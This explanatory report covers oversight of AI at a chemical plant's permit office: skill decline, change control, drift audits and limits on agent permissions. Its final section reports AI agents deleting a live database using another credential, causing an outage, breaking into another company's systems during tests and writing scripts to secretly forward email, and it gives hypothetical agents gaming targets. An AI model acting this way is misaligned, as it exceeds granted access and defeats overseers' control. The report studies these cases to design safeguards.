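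A plant therefore has good reason to measure how well its staff work without the AI, but no basis for predicting how fast their skills will decline. Staff concern can't replace measurement. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but the survey doesn't show whether they had lost any.

### Protecting time and skill

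Not every skill is worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The permit office should ask which skills people need when the assistant is wrong or unavailable. Staff will need to trace pipes for as long as drawings can be wrong, but they may never again need to lay out a neat permit form by hand.

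The plant can limit how much each reviewer handles, schedule some work to be done without the AI, practise responding to failures and keep enough staff in the office to cover an outage. The costs below assume six permit writers, who each produce 10 permits a day without the assistant and 15 with it.

| Measure | Cost to the permit office | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the two reviewers to 70 permits a day | 20 fewer permits a day than the writers can draft | Reviews take less than ten minutes on average, or one permit starts to cover several jobs |
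| Work without the AI one day a fortnight | 30 fewer permits that day, or about 3% of output | Managers cancel the day when work is heavy, or writers miss more errors on it than they used to |
| Hold a surprise drill each quarter | Half a day's output, or 45 permits, plus preparation | Staff know the date and the scenario, or recovery takes longer each time |
| Employ enough writers to issue 90 permits a day in an outage | Three more writers | The writers produce fewer than 10 permits a day each in a drill |

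A limit on the number of permits is simple, but a limit on minutes of review is safer because bigger jobs take longer to review. Air traffic managers already set similar limits when they hold aircraft on the ground to keep a controller's airspace from overloading. The plant could instead hire a third reviewer, which would bring the work back to 71% of the available time. But if, before opening the draft, reviewers also decided which valves to lock, and this raised the time per permit to 15 minutes, the plant would need four or five reviewers to keep the same slack. Some of the time the AI saves in drafting would then go into review. Safety analysts also need protected review time when managers are tempted to shorten a study because they have an AI draft.

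Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish study suggests working regularly without AI may not be enough, because those doctors did 47% of their examinations without it and their unaided detection rate still fell. AI-free work also gives little practice at catching rare errors. Before the AI was introduced, each permit writer prepared 2,500 permits a year and came across a wrong drawing about 12 times. One AI-free day a fortnight would give each writer 250 permits and about one wrong drawing a year. The writers would stay used to walking the pipework, but they would rarely practise noticing a mismatch. The office could add practice walks in which writers compare the pipework with old drawings known to be wrong.

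Unlike a planned AI-free day, a drill tests the moment of failure. The system administrator might switch off the assistant mid-morning, when the writers have half-finished plans, and see whether they can tell which drafts are still safe to use. Another drill could feed the assistant an out-of-date drawing and measure how long somebody takes to stop relying on it. Both drills should use copies of closed permits so that a mistake cannot reach a fitter.

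An AI outage is worst for a plant that has come to depend on 90 permits a day. A five-day outage leaves 150 permits undone if the six writers can still produce 60 a day, and 250 if they have slowed to 40. Employing three more writers would prevent the backlog but cancel the labour saved by the AI, so most plants would do better to agree beforehand which jobs can wait. Some maintenance, such as repairing a relief valve, can't wait because it keeps the plant safe. The plant also needs a plan for the week after the outage, when managers will want to clear the backlog but two reviewers can handle at most 84 permits a day.

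### Competence in the frameworks

The main frameworks all call for competent people, but they focus on what people know when they start or when they finish a course. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent overseers, but not to check a year later whether those people can still do the work. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine what competence its staff need and to evaluate whether any training it gives them has worked. The NIST framework calls for an assessment of operators' proficiency with the AI system, but someone could become very good at using the permit assistant while forgetting how to trace a pipe.

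The American chemical rule comes closer with its refresher training, but that training covers the written procedures and may not extend to permit writers. Annex 19, the aviation standard, leaves the most room for a better measure, because an airline could make its planners' unaided accuracy one of the safety indicators it must monitor, though the annex doesn't require it to choose that indicator.

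None of these frameworks sets a maximum workload for a reviewer. Article 26 comes closest. It requires that overseers get the support they need, which a regulator could interpret as including enough time. A plant that wants a firmer rule has to write its own. For example, it could require the office to return to 60 permits a day if the average review time falls below eight minutes or if writers miss more than 2 in 10 known mismatches on a practice walk.

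## Controlling changes to the AI and detecting when it gets worse

The permit office's measurements so far, including its reviewers' miss rate and the time a review takes, apply to one particular assistant. That assistant is a hosted service, so it runs on the supplier's computers and the office uses it over a network. The supplier can replace the model overnight without changing the screen the permit writers see.

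### What counts as a change

Five things could change at the permit office:

- The supplier releases a new version of the model.
- Somebody edits the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to draft a plan.
- The drawing office gives the assistant new reference documents.
- A new group, such as contractors' supervisors, starts using it.
- Somebody uses it for a job that nobody approved, such as planning electrical isolations.

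Medical devices that use generative AI can change in even more ways. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) also lists changes to how the system looks up documents, the guardrails that restrict its answers, the software that coordinates its steps, and the user interface.

Even a one-sentence prompt edit that nobody outside the office sees should be taken seriously, because an edit meant to help can make a model worse at part of its task. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models extract the details from 500 air traffic control messages, and tried several prompts with four of the models. With a bare description of the task, the models correctly extracted 21% of headings and 19% of conditions, such as "after passing" a certain point. Adding worked examples raised these figures to 74% and 59%. When the prompt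 also contained written rules about air traffic control, headings rose slightly to 77%, but conditions fell to 54%.

A new source of input can do far more damage. An earlier study, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-4o-mini on ground control messages from Singapore's Changi Airport. The model was given the same messages, with the same prompt, as clean transcripts and as the output of speech recognition software. Its risk-weighted score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.45 on the clean transcripts to 0.07 on the output of one widely used recogniser. The equivalent at the permit office might be a batch of scanned old drawings.

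People may skip assessing a change to an AI component because they have already classed the component as harmless. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in cars. Its worked example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A standard analysis of malfunctions puts the feature's unintended activation in the class that needs no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible. A second analysis covers the possibility that the software misjudges the road while working as designed, and it finds a hazard that could cause severe injury.

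### Replacement in kind and substantial modification

The American chemical rule's exemption for a replacement in kind works for a pump because the design specification gives the flow, pressure and materials that a new pump must match. A plant that subscribes to an AI service usually has no specification of how the model must behave, so nobody can show that a new version is a replacement in kind. The plant should therefore treat the new version as a change.

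The plant could write the missing specification. It might require the assistant to list every valve correctly on 300 past jobs and to decline to draft from an illegible drawing. A version that met these requirements could reasonably count as a replacement in kind, though an inspector might not accept it. Passing 300 jobs without an error shows only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

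The EU AI Act, by contrast, treats a change to a system already on the market or in use as a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not plan for the change in the original conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change affects the system's compliance or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. This test matters only for high-risk systems, so it is more relevant to the gas supplier than to the chemical plant. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

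| Change | Replacement in kind? | Substantial modification of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | No, unless the plant has specified the assistant's behaviour and the new version meets the specification | Probably not if the provider planned and assessed it; otherwise yes, if it affects compliance |
| Edited prompt | No, because it changes how the office drafts plans | Depends on the edit; removing an instruction to flag uncertain readings might qualify |
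| New reference documents | Arguably yes for a corrected drawing in the same format; no for a new type of document | Rarely, although the deployer must still make sure its input data is relevant |
| New user group | No, because the people and their training have changed | Only if the provider assessed the system for a narrower group |
| Unapproved use | No | Yes, if it alters the intended purpose |

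The two tests can give opposite answers. If the provider planned for a new version, the AI Act may require nothing further, but the plant still has to check how that version affects its permits. New users can also introduce risk, even when the AI stays the same. For example, contractors' supervisors may never have seen the pipework, so they could send a draft straight to review that an experienced writer would question.

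### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed method for handling planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified future changes when it first applies to sell the device.

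Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, and wants to extend it to images from another make of scanner. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the process would go like this:

1. The company describes the planned change. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The description covers whether each change happens automatically or by hand, whether it reaches every customer or only some sites, and how often updates will come.
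2. The company writes a protocol for making the change. It covers how the company will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and update the device. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people training the model.
3. The company assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they add up to.
4. FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
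5. When the company later makes the change, it tests the modified software against the original version and against the most recent one. If the software fails and the company cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change.
6. If the software passes, the company releases it, updates the instructions, tells users what is different and monitors how the device performs.

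Two details of the fifth step are worth copying anywhere. The first is that updates are tested against the original version, which prevents a gradual decline in performance. Suppose the permit plant accepted any update that added no more than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate of the version before it. Five updates could each pass and together raise the rate from 0.5% to 1%. The second is that the company may repeat a failed test only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without that restriction, a version with a 20% chance of passing any one test would have a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

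Changes made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the X-ray company could not use the plan to add tumour detection. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. Departing from an authorised plan generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and FDA can then seize it or seek an injunction.

FDA issued this guidance in December 2024 and, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), reissued it on 18 August 2025. FDA lists the 2025 edition as final. Like most FDA guidance, it makes recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the law in another way. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, FDA's priorities for 2026 include finalising companion guidance for medical devices in general. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators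 has published its own guidance for software.

Few manufacturers have used the method. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that of 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers who did the count called this a missed opportunity and could not say why so few manufacturers had used one.

### Why the plans suit a manufacturer better than a hospital

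A manufacturer that trains its own model decides when to change it, holds the test data and can refuse to release a version that fails, but a hospital that buys the service has none of this control. The plan's duties also fall on the manufacturer, and the hospital mostly has to read what the manufacturer sends. In the study that Eglovitch describes, 74% of the plans reported how the company would notify users. Of those, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% used direct correspondence, so a hospital could miss a change if nobody reread the manual.

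The manufacturer's plan also doesn't cover changes the hospital makes itself. If the hospital starts using the X-ray software in a ward with much sicker patients, the software stays the same and the manufacturer may not know about the move.

Manufacturers lose some of their advantage when they build on another company's model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) points out that many generative products rely on another company's technology, which that company may update after the device is on sale. The device maker then has much the same problem as the hospital, because it is also a customer.

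FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper in August 2026 and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy, according to FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own version of it, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper also discusses letting a model's developer submit a file about the model to FDA. The device maker would still have to show independently that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

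A buyer can still use this method. The permit office's contract could require the supplier to print the version number on every draft, give a month's notice of a new version and keep the old one running during that month. The office could then run both versions on 300 closed jobs where somebody has confirmed the correct valves by checking the pipework. Because the answers are on file, software can do most of the comparison in an afternoon. If the new version fails, the office stays on the old one while the supplier investigates, and goes back to drafting by hand if the month ends before the problem is fixed. A small customer may not get these terms, but it can run the 300 jobs every week and at least find out within days that something has changed.

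Such a test covers only the software. A new version might make fewer mistakes and write more fluent explanations, leading reviewers to check less. After a major update, the office should therefore also repeat its seeded-error test. When a new group starts using the software, the software test doesn't help, so the office has to test the users.

### When nothing has changed except the world

Drift is harder to manage because the conditions around the model change without anyone releasing a new version. At the plant, contractors might adopt different drawing symbols, or a maintenance shutdown might leave twice as many drawings out of date. A check of how well the assistant reads drawings would not reveal that more of them were out of date.

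A model from the health records company Epic estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 American hospitals around the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020 (JAMA Network Open, 2021). Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, which meant 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

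COVID-19 patients were often very ill, and some did have sepsis, so the count does not show how many of the extra alerts were false. The change was also easy to notice because nurses suddenly saw many more warnings. If the model had instead begun to miss patients, the hospitals would have seen fewer alerts and might have mistaken that for an improvement.

It is uncertain how many users would notice a quieter decline. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that, of the American hospitals using predictive models in 2023, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Monitoring accuracy requires checking it, so at most 61% were monitoring it on their own data. A federal survey covering 2024 was more encouraging, with about four in five hospitals reporting some evaluation or monitoring after a model went into use. Both surveys rely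 on hospitals' own reports, and some hospitals might count an annual committee meeting as monitoring. The 2026 figures on change control plans concern manufacturers, and there seems to be no comparable survey of chemical plants.

For hospitals that do monitor, Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* gives the example of combining automated alerts for drifting data with periodic review by radiologists. Using both makes sense because software can easily detect changes in the inputs, but only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether the outputs have become worse.

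### How long an audit takes to detect a problem

Suppose the permit office audits a random sample of drafts by walking the pipework, and calls a permit faulty if the drafted plan lists the wrong valves. The normal rate is 0.5%. The office wants to know if it rises to 1%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of permits it must audit is approximately

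n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ is the raised rate. The constant 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.005 and p₁ = 0.01, n is about 1,600.

If the office audits 5% of its 90 daily permits, it checks 4.5 a day and needs 356 working days. That is just under a year if the plant issues permits every day, and about 17 months if it works 250 days a year.

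| Permits audited each day | Working days to reach 1,600 | Faulty permits drafted in that time, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (5%) | 356 | 320 |
| 10 | 160 | 144 |
| 22.5 (25%) | 71 | 64 |
| 90 (all of them) | 18 | 16 |

Even with 1,600 audits, the office expects only 8 faulty permits at the normal rate and 16 at the raised one. If it treats 13 or more as a warning, it will detect the rise about 81% of the time and have a false alarm about 6% of the time, slightly more than it wanted. These figures assume that the rate has already risen when the audit begins. If it rises halfway through, the results will include months at the normal rate, which makes the rise harder to detect. A running tally that gives recent results more weight would help with this, but the office would still have few faults to count.

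Large changes are much easier to detect: the office needs only about 275 audits, or 61 working days at 4.5 a day, to detect a rise from 0.5% to 2%. A light audit is therefore reasonable protection against a large rise, but poor protection against a doubling. When the office knows about a change, it can use the 300 closed jobs to get some indication of the effect the same afternoon, which is the best argument for requiring the supplier to announce its updates.

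### Errors that an average hides

The calculation so far counts all faulty permits equally, but 18 of the office's 90 daily jobs involve acid or high pressure. Suppose the error rate doubles in those jobs, from 0.5% to 1%, and stays the same in the other 72. The overall rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%. Detecting that rise in a random sample would take about 33,000 audits, or 29 years at 4.5 audits a day. If the office did the same number of audits each day but only on the 18 dangerous jobs, it would need 356 working days, which is still slow.

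An average can also hide which part of an answer is wrong. A permit form might have 20 entries, 5 for valves and 15 for details such as the job number and date. A draft with one valve missing still has 19 of 20 entries right, or 95%. An update that cut the assistant's mistakes from 20 per thousand permits to 10 would look like an improvement even if missing valves rose from 1 to 5.

The air traffic control benchmark, built by Chang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, measures this problem directly. Five controllers labelled the 500 messages, and the researchers used ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to weight each kind of information by importance. Altitudes, runways and aircraft callsigns got a weight of 1, conditions 0.5, and the name of the controller's station 0.2.

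The researchers then compared ways of scoring a model's answer. The conventional score, F1, balances the items the model missed against those it wrongly added, and counts every kind of item equally. Their own score takes the items needed for each instruction and multiplies where an ordinary average would add. If the missed items carry a share f of the total weight, a weighted average gives

1 − f

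while the multiplied score gives approximately

10^(−5f)

In one of their examples, the model writes flight level 250 where the controller said 240. The weighted average is 0.68 and the multiplied score is 0.02. When the model gets the name of the ground station wrong, the scores are 0.92 and 0.39. On the permit form, if the five valves share all the weight equally, a plan that leaves one out would have a weighted average of 0.8 and a multiplied score of 0.1.

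GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models without special prompting, scored 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the multiplied score. The multiplied score was lower because correct minor details couldn't make up for a missed major one. Weighting alone didn't cause the drop, since GPT-5.4's weighted average was 0.774.

GPT-5.4's score of 0.541 depends partly on how the formula was set up, so it isn't the share of instructions the model understood. The 5 in the formula comes from a small constant that the researchers chose to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With a larger constant, the plan with the missing valve would score 0.4. The ranking of the models stayed mostly stable when the researchers varied such choices. On a simpler measure, GPT-5.4 got every required part right in 44% of messages. That figure somewhat understates its accuracy, because some correct headings were counted as wrong when the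 model attached extra words to them. Across 200 outputs, the multiplied score agreed better than F1 with controllers' own ratings of acceptability, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.44.

The second half of the benchmark may be more useful to someone buying a system. Pilots repeat instructions back so that controllers can catch mistakes. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 of these readbacks, 700 of them with deliberate errors, and asked models to rate the danger of each. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus scored almost the same at extracting information (0.338 and 0.343) and at judging whether a readback was correct (79% and 78%). But GPT-4o-mini underrated the danger in 459 cases, compared with 49 for Qwen-Plus. Only the 700 faulty readbacks had any danger to underrate, so GPT-4o-mini underrated about two-thirds of them.

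A buyer who compared only accuracy would have picked GPT-4o-mini by a small margin. But the count of underrated dangers can mislead too. A small version of Llama underrated the fewest, but it assigned the right level of danger only 24% of the time, so most of its ratings were too high. Adding rules and examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt cut the number of dangers it underrated from 459 to 49. A later edit to that prompt could presumably bring some of them back.

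The earlier Changi study found a similar pattern. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.75 for recovering the details of an instruction, but got the type of instruction and every critical detail right in only 42% of messages. Leading models often identified more than 94% of callsigns, while some models found fewer than 20% of runways. Runways made up only 68 of the 4,779 labelled items, so a model that missed every one would lose just 1.4 percentage points on a simple count of correct items.

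Both tests use fixed sets of messages, and Chang and colleagues warn that theirs cannot show how often errors occur in live traffic or whether a system is ready for use. Newer models will probably score higher, but the permit office can use the approach without relying on the scores. It can keep a separate count for each type of error that could injure somebody and refuse any update that raises any of those counts.

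### Why staff rarely report the errors they fix

The audit checks 5% of permits, but writers, reviewers and fitters between them read every permit. They will often be the first to notice that the assistant has become worse, but others can act on this only if they report it.

Writers and reviewers often have no reason to report errors in a draft. A writer who notices a missing valve adds it and moves on, because the rest of the draft looks fine and completing it is part of the job. If nobody notices the missing valve, nobody can report it. A reviewer who corrects a valve number in ten seconds is unlikely to spend ten minutes filling in a form about it, especially when 30 permits are waiting.

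Article 73 of the EU AI Act deals with serious incidents, and the American chemical rule deals with actual or possible catastrophic releases, so both start too late to help. Reporting has been required for medical devices for decades, but even there, Boris Babic and colleagues concluded in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 that the FDA's adverse event database is not good enough to assess the safety of AI devices. A device report traditionally describes a malfunction or an injury, and has no obvious place for a slightly incomplete answer.

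A plant can learn little from voluntary reports alone. The office gets about 112 wrong plans a year, and its reviewers catch six in ten, or about 67. If they report one in ten of those, the manager sees about seven reports a year. If errors doubled, the manager would see 13 or 14. But a canteen poster asking people to report more could produce the same increase without any change in the number of errors.

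The office can avoid much of this by having software save the assistant's first draft and compare it with the plan that the reviewer signs. The software then records every correction, including those nobody thinks worth mentioning. Most differences will be stylistic, so the software should flag those where somebody added, removed or renumbered a valve. Like an override rate, this count doesn't include errors that everyone missed, but it gives the office about 67 records a year instead of seven reports.

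For a correction that might have mattered, a person still has to explain what happened. A usable near-miss report would contain the following.

| What to record | Who supplies it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and of the prompt | Software | Shows whether errors began after an update |
| The input, including the issue number of the drawing | Software | Separates a misread drawing from a wrong one |
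| The draft exactly as the assistant first produced it | Software | The same request may give a different answer tomorrow |
| What the reviewer saw, including any warnings, notes from a walk or earlier permits | Software, checked by the reviewer | Shows what the reviewer had available to catch the error |
| What was wrong and how somebody noticed | The person who noticed | Shows whether the catch came from a safeguard or from luck |
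| What could have happened if nobody had noticed | The person who noticed | Lets the plant deal with dangerous errors first |

The person has to write only two or three sentences, about as much as anyone will write on a busy shift. The fifth row is easy to leave out and may be the most valuable. An answer such as "I checked the photograph" describes a check the plant can require for every permit. If the answer is "I happened to remember that pipe", the plant would have sent fitters to a live line had that person been off that day.

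The version number matters because there are few reports. It is hard to conclude much from seven reports spread over a year, but if six of them arrive in the three weeks after an update, the office has good reason to go back to the old version the same day and investigate afterwards. Somebody must have the authority to do that. Otherwise nobody will act on the reports until the next monthly meeting, and by then the office will have issued nearly 1,900 more permits.

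## Limiting what AI agents may do without approval

Until now the permit office's assistant has only written drafts, which a person had to sign before anyone acted on them. Suppose the plant adds an AI agent that closes permits in the maintenance system. The control room treats a closed permit as confirmation that the fitters have finished and the line can go back into service. If the agent closes one too early, an operator may fill the pipe within minutes, while somebody is still working on it.

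### How an agent's errors spread

A supervisor who closes permits by hand might take five minutes on each. If a software fault marked every job as complete, the supervisor would probably notice something odd by the third permit. An agent that takes 20 seconds per permit could close all 90 in half an hour.

Other software may then act on the result. Suppose a second agent schedules equipment for start-up once it has no open permits. It treats the first agent's record as fact, so if the record wrongly shows no open permits, it schedules the start-up anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, warns that one agent's invented output can pass to others that accept it as true. Errors also add up along a chain. If each of five agents handles 99% of cases correctly when its input is right,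 and none checks its input, the chain handles only about 95% correctly (0.99⁵).

An agent can also meet its target in a way nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a computer system running, which switches off security updates that require a restart. An agent told to reduce the number of overdue permits could do so by closing them.

### Why assessing one system at a time falls short

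The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by intended purpose. The closing agent's purpose might be to close permits with complete paperwork, and the second agent's might be to schedule equipment with no open permits. Each could pass an assessment for its own purpose, but together they could start a pump while a fitter has it open.

The stated purpose is also a poor guide to what an agent can do, which depends on its permissions and tools. If the plant lets the closing agent edit job records to correct spelling mistakes, the model and its purpose stay the same, but the agent can now change the evidence that a job is finished. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that checks an agent's permissions only when it installs the agent, while other agents gradually come to rely on that agent's output.

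They consider analysing components separately insufficient, and recommend STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method. An STPA team at the plant would list "close permit" and "start pump" as instructions and ask how each agent determines that the pipe is clear. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, also calls for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

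The plant can keep its existing frameworks and put every new permission through management of change, as it would a new valve. But it will have to work out the details itself, because CISA and ASD's ACSC find that current international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office computing rather than physical plant.

### Separating failure from harm

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* offers a way to calculate what a permission adds to the risk. Its formula for the expected loss from one decision is

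E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. A better model reduces P(F), while approvals, alarms and interlocks reduce P(H | F, A).

The formula's two main assumptions are that harm occurs only after a failure and that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. If every wrong action the system carries out also causes harm, the middle term is the probability that nothing stops a wrong action. A plant can measure this probability by attempting wrong actions in a test copy of its system and counting how many get through.

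Suppose the closing agent wrongly closes 1 permit in 1,000. At 90 permits a day, 250 days a year, that is 22.5 wrong closures a year. The harm is a line returning to service too early, and its severity is the number of people hurt, which averages 0.05 because usually nobody is next to the opening. If the agent acts alone, other people miss 9 wrong closures in 10. A human approver would miss 4 in 10, as the office's reviewers did in the seeded-error test. An interlock that physically keeps the valves shut fails 1 time in 50.

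| Arrangement | P(H \| F, A) | Lines returned too early each year | People hurt each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 0.9 | 20 | 1.0 |
| A person approves each closure | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Agent acts alone, with an interlock | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Halving the agent's error rate without adding a control would leave about 0.5 injuries a year, slightly more than adding a mediocre approver would. The interlock reduces injuries to about one every 50 years. These results assume the safeguards fail independently, which would be false if the approver and everyone else relied on the same record.

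The algebra follows from the assumptions, but nobody has validated the framework against real incidents. The paper leaves validation to future work and estimates that it would require more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them involving low automation. Researchers would also need to know how many similar systems ran without an incident. The numbers in the paper's examples are invented or assumed, including those for a lender that cuts its expected loss from $1,275 to $225 per decision by adding human review.

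The scale for A also needs work. A runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three ratings: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect a failure. A system that decides alone scores 1 on the first rating, so its A stays at 1 however quickly somebody can stop it. A system whose decisions a person approves should score at least 0.5, but the paper gives the lender with human review 0.1.

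The paper's main case study is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. The paper derives a 98% probability of failure from this loss, but a single loss cannot show how likely it was beforehand.

The distinction between failure and harm is useful even without reliable numbers. A plant that assesses only an agent's accuracy has considered just one of the three terms. The second assumption is especially questionable for agents, because an agent that handles more cases will also meet more unusual ones. According to the paper, an agent's failures can also compound over several actions before anyone detects them.

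### Incidents at technology companies

The clearest recent incidents come from software companies, where agents already have access to live systems. The companies reported no injuries, but the incidents show which limits on agents worked.

In December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud computing. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused the 13-hour outage. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval for the change. Amazon blames user error, specifically an engineer whose role had "broader permissions than expected" (quoted in Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*), and argues that misconfigured access can cause an incident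 with any developer tool. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Both explanations may be correct. An engineer probably had too much access, and an agent working under that engineer's role had the same access. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to the company's statement in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, but users configure which actions it can take. A plant should therefore set an agent's limits where its users cannot relax them.

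On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that some firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect cars. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it had a problem with its login details, then used a different credential to delete the data. The deletion went through without a confirmation prompt, according to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*.

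In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion. Railway hosted the database, and the credential gave access to the customer's entire account. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could undo them, but the agent used the interface meant for other software, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the deleted data. It now applies the 48-hour delay to that interface as well, and also delays the deletion of backups.

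When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, but Crane was right to conclude that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Withholding a permission blocks that route to an action entirely, while a written instruction only makes the action less likely.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents' actions were unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the tests. Hindustan Times reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. A permit agent is much less likely to attack another company, because nobody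 is testing its hacking skills, but even an hour's delay in detecting an unintended action at the plant could be too long.

### Four choices for the permit agent

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They note that such models usually run in business systems, away from the equipment. Closing a permit in the maintenance system is a safety decision because it determines when operators may fill a pipe. A manager might still think the advice doesn't apply, because the maintenance system looks like a business system.

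**Read-only access** is the most restrictive choice. The two agencies and their partners give the example of AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance from data it can read but not change, while staff monitor its predictions and keep a log. They also prefer that the plant send data out to the AI rather than give it a permanent connection into the plant's network. The permit office could send the agent a copy of its records every hour, and the agent would list the permits that look ready to close and any that contradict other records, such as a finished job whose fitters have not signed out. A wrong entry could still mislead somebody, but the agent could not close a permit itself.

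**Proposals that need approval** let the agent fill in the closure form and attach its evidence, but the fitters' supervisor closes the permit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The supervisor should check the job at the pipe, not just the agent's summary.

Technical controls also have to enforce the approval requirement. If the agent's login can close permits and the agent is merely instructed to wait, the plant has the same weakness as in the PocketOS case. The login should only allow the agent to save proposals.

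A proposal stage also leaves time to catch a dangerous plan. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company was uncertain about the cause. Requiring a separate system or person to approve such scripts creates a chance to find them before they run.

**Reversible actions within limits** let the agent act first and people correct it afterwards. This works only if people can undo the action before it causes harm. The office can reopen a permit in the database at any time, but that will not help once an operator has filled the line. The plant could delay each closure by two hours and notify the fitters, who could cancel it. It could also limit the agent to five closures an hour. If somebody checks every two hours, a fault could then cause at most 10 wrong closures between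 checks, instead of 90.

**A conventional interlock** prevents an action until a physical condition is met. For example, a washing machine's door stays locked while there is water in the drum. At the plant, the fitters could put the keys to the locked valves in a steel box, and each fitter could lock it with their own padlock. Nobody could get the keys until every fitter had removed their padlock, whatever the maintenance system showed. The agencies' 2026 guidance calls for constraints agents cannot override, and a steel box meets this requirement better than software the agent can access.

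The interlock covers only the hazard it was designed for. The box keeps the chosen valves shut, but it does not help if the fitters locked the wrong ones because a drawing was wrong. A later change could also defeat it. If the plant replaced the padlocks with an electronic lock that opened when a permit closed, the agent would control the interlock too.

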